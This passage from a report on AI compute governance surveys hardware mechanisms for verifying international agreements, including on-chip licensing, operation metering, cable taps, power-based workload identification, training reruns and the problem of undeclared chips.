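3. The authority signs a licence for each number.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the work, and the chip's results become useless.

The random number stops an owner from using one licence twice. The allowance disappears when the chip loses power, so an owner can't keep a fully licensed chip in a warehouse either.

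Petrie estimates that the circuit for checking a signature needs about 9,000 logic gates, and allows roughly 40,000 transistors for the whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors. For 10,000 blocks, the calculation is

(10,000 × 40,000) / 80,000,000,000 = 400 million / 80 billion = 0.5%

The circuits take up little area, but an attacker has to defeat thousands of them without damaging the functions next to them. If a laboratory could disable one block a minute, it would need about a week for a single chip and about 190 years for a fleet of 10,000 chips, using one machine.

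Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough once designers add protection against side channels and power disturbances. If each block needed five times as many, the total would still be only 2.5% of the chip. Side channels are also less of a concern for Petrie's main design, which stores a public key and so has no secret to steal. Protection against power disturbances would still take up space.

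A flaw shared by all the blocks would be more serious, because an attacker could use it on every block at once. Petrie suggests mixing several designs, including one that uses no cryptography. In that design, the authority and the block share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must reveal 50 of them, which the block picks at random. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the bits and would have to guess about 25 for a new licence. With a one-second delay per attempt, trying all 2²⁵ combinations would take just over a year.

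The licences could be hard to manage. In one calculation, Petrie assumes two licences per block per day. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, the authority would have to sign 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 a second. Computers can do this, but the signing keys would be in constant use, which makes them harder to protect than keys stored in a vault. Officials from several governments also couldn't approve each licence by hand, so they would have to agree on a policy and let a machine apply it.

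### Counting operations

A licence that permits a set number of operations needs a meter to count them, which today's rules lack. The EU's 10²⁵-operation threshold, for example, relies on figures that developers report themselves.

The cheapest way to meter a chip's use is with counters that already exist. Nvidia's H100 has them for arithmetic, memory use and network traffic, and a licence could set a maximum for each. But Nvidia built these counters for finding faults, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner. He would use them for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and use sealed guarantee processors for treaties.

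Inspectors can learn little from one chip's operation count unless they know which model the operations helped train. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, an openly published language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train. Its developer could have reported the training as 58 unrelated runs of 10²² operations each. The meter would have to follow a model from one run to the next to detect this, so the flexHEG design tracks data moving between chips as well as arithmetic inside them.

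### Checking from outside the chip

Rival states that distrust each other's chips can monitor them with separate equipment. A state could inspect or build that equipment itself and attach it to existing chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. The taps would record only hashes of that information. An auditor would later pick some of the hashes and demand the data behind them, and a facility that keeps the data secret would check whether the data match what the operator declared.

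An operator might still hide a message in the timing of the signals or in unused parts of a network packet, so Cankaya and colleagues add a gateway to remove these channels. Their taps split the light in optical fibres so that each side can examine the same traffic with its own equipment, without needing a processor that both sides trust. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months, plus a modest sum for parts. The taps are meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the building, but a state could still use those results inside it.

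Power measurement is closer to working hardware. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution power readings, although it measures a chip from outside and doesn't control the chip's data. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses measurements from an Nvidia H200. Its published data include 930 genuine and 680 adversarial recordings, each five seconds long, covering 17 open AI models and 25 other kinds of work.

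The adversarial recordings are important because earlier tests used the computers of cooperative operators. Ansari reports that classifiers had identified AI training with 95% accuracy on those computers, but that nobody had systematically tested them against deliberate disguise. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites further H200 recordings in which researchers hid periods of training inside work declared as serving users. A treaty would need similar tests on whole clusters, where thousands of chips share a power supply.

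Inspectors can also rerun part of the declared work. During training, the system saves snapshots of the model at random moments and stores their hashes. The developer later supplies the matching snapshots, with the code and data that led from one to the next, and inspectors repeat some of those steps on a computer that both sides trust. As with seals, a small random sample can be enough. If the developer has falsified 1% of 10,000 training segments and a rerun always exposes a false one, checking 300 gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one and uses 3% of the original computing.

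Rerunning only shows that the declared work is real. Baker and colleagues therefore combine it with power readings, which indicate how much work the chips did in total. If the declared work accounts for much less than the total, the operator has to explain the difference. If the estimate of total work is off by 5%, a state with 100,000 chips could hide a project that used 5,000 of them.

Baker and colleagues say both parts are unfinished. Researchers still need to predict how much power a given workload should use, and to detect code written to pass a partial rerun while doing something else. Repeated runs of the same model also differ slightly, which makes honestly reported results harder to match.

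### How ready the mechanisms are

In April 2026, Ansari published a taxonomy of 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI. He reviewed policy and engineering literature from 2022 to 2026, merged overlapping proposals and rated each mechanism on a four-point scale. Where sources disagreed, he used the more cautious rating. Some mechanisms have more than one rating because their simpler versions are more developed.

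| Readiness | What the rating means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | On-site inspection, cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer identity checks, chip registries, software location checks |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip metering, proof of how a model was trained, guarantee processors, off-switches |
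| Speculative | An idea without a clear way to build it | Training runs that start only when several governments sign |

Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are among the least ready. Those that are deployable mainly suit a government regulating companies on its own territory. He bases his readiness ratings on published claims, not his own tests, so they are more useful for comparing mechanisms than for predicting when they will work. A high rating doesn't mean a mechanism would withstand a hostile state. Ansari rates inspection as deployable, but cites researchers who think the most demanding audits, designed to detect active deception, are not yet feasible.

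He relays an earlier estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, which would then take 4 more years to spread widely. Had they started when his paper appeared, the process would end between late 2031 and spring 2034. Petrie and Aarne estimate a similar range, 3.7 to 7.9 years, for guarantee processors built into chips. That includes 1 to 4 years to change the leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to displace old ones in frontier AI development.

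They also wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the current wave of data-centre construction. Even their shortest estimate, counted from April 2025, runs to the end of 2028, so only equipment added to existing chips could have met the 2027 date.

A few governments could now require new security features in the world's advanced chips, but Ansari warns that they will have less control if China or others build up their own production during the years it takes to develop those features.

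### Chips that nobody has declared

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for AI agreements and find that most of the attention goes to preventing cheating in monitored data centres. They expect hidden chips to be the harder problem.

Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China without identifying the owners, and the others belong to a mix of small companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these and leave about a million unaccounted for. Identifying a chip's owner doesn't establish its location, however. In a separate effort that looked only at large sites, Epoch located the buildings for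 just 15% of the chips.

Satellites can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. Four sites are too few to establish a detection limit, and the researchers acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

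How much a small hidden site matters depends on what the agreement forbids. The strictest of the eight proposals bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, while two others set the limit at 10²⁷. The table assumes that each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, about a fifth of the H100's peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic.

| H100s or equivalent | What is visible from above | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
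|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 10 months | 790 years |

Under the looser limit, a cheating state would need about 100,000 chips to finish a forbidden run within a year. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of that size would be hard to hide, though they can't rule out that a state could do it. Under the strict limit, one container could hold enough chips. An agreement with a strict limit therefore depends on finding sites too small for satellites to detect.

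Electricity records don't help much at that scale either, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as 100 H100s. People who know about a secret site may be a better source. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. These need little new technology, but they depend on someone who is willing to talk or can't lie convincingly.

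New chips are easier to control than existing ones because few factories can make them. If inspectors tracked every advanced chip from the factory onwards, states would have to find hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

### Older chips and falling computing needs

Millions of chips already in use have no guarantee processor or licence check. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing a server's network card with one that contains a guarantee processor, since data for other servers already passes through that card. An owner could disconnect such a card more easily than a circuit inside the chip, so the card would also need an enclosure. Seals and cameras could be ready sooner. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that states gather all their AI chips in monitored buildings, where inspectors could cut the power to any they couldn't verify.

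Waiting for the old chips to become obsolete is a weaker solution, because a chip that is too slow for the leading developers still works. Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing, and they can train a small model on the answers of a larger one. If a dangerous ability comes to need a tenth of the computing it needs today, a hidden site with 1,000 chips can do what now takes 10,000.

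Training is also becoming easier to spread across distant sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes, which left little traffic for an inspector to notice.

Running a finished model takes even fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a ban on certain AI research, with software that checks what users ask their models to do. States could have high confidence in such a ban only if virtually every relevant cluster ran the software.

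Supporters of flexHEGs accept that the chips could govern only the most computing-intensive work, but argue that sealed chips could also keep the most capable models from spreading. A model trained inside the system would leave it only in encrypted form, readable by other approved chips, so a group with a container of old GPUs couldn't run a stolen copy. This is a good argument for models trained after the system is in place, but it doesn't apply to models that developers have already published or that a hidden site trains for itself.

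### Who could switch the chips off

A system that can remotely stop a forbidden training run could also stop a hospital's computers during a trade dispute. Ansari considers this a greater obstacle to remote shutdown than the engineering, because a few chip-producing countries, led by the United States, would control the shutdowns. The IAEA has no comparable power over the reactors it inspects.

Requiring several states to approve any enforcement, the usual safeguard, doesn't prevent all harm, because a system that stops chips when a licence or update fails to arrive can do harm without anyone deciding to enforce anything. Petrie would issue licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't immediately stop a data centre, and keep copies of the signing keys in several places in case someone destroys one.

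States could instead use guarantee processors only to verify compliance. Nobody could then use them to disable another country's chips, and a state that discovered a violation would have to respond through diplomacy, sanctions or its own AI programme. Rivals could probably accept this version first, since they would give up some secrecy but no control.

Enforcement would also bind some countries more than others. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that a state able to make advanced chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing chips without the enforcement mechanism. Malaysia imports its AI chips, so it would not have this option.
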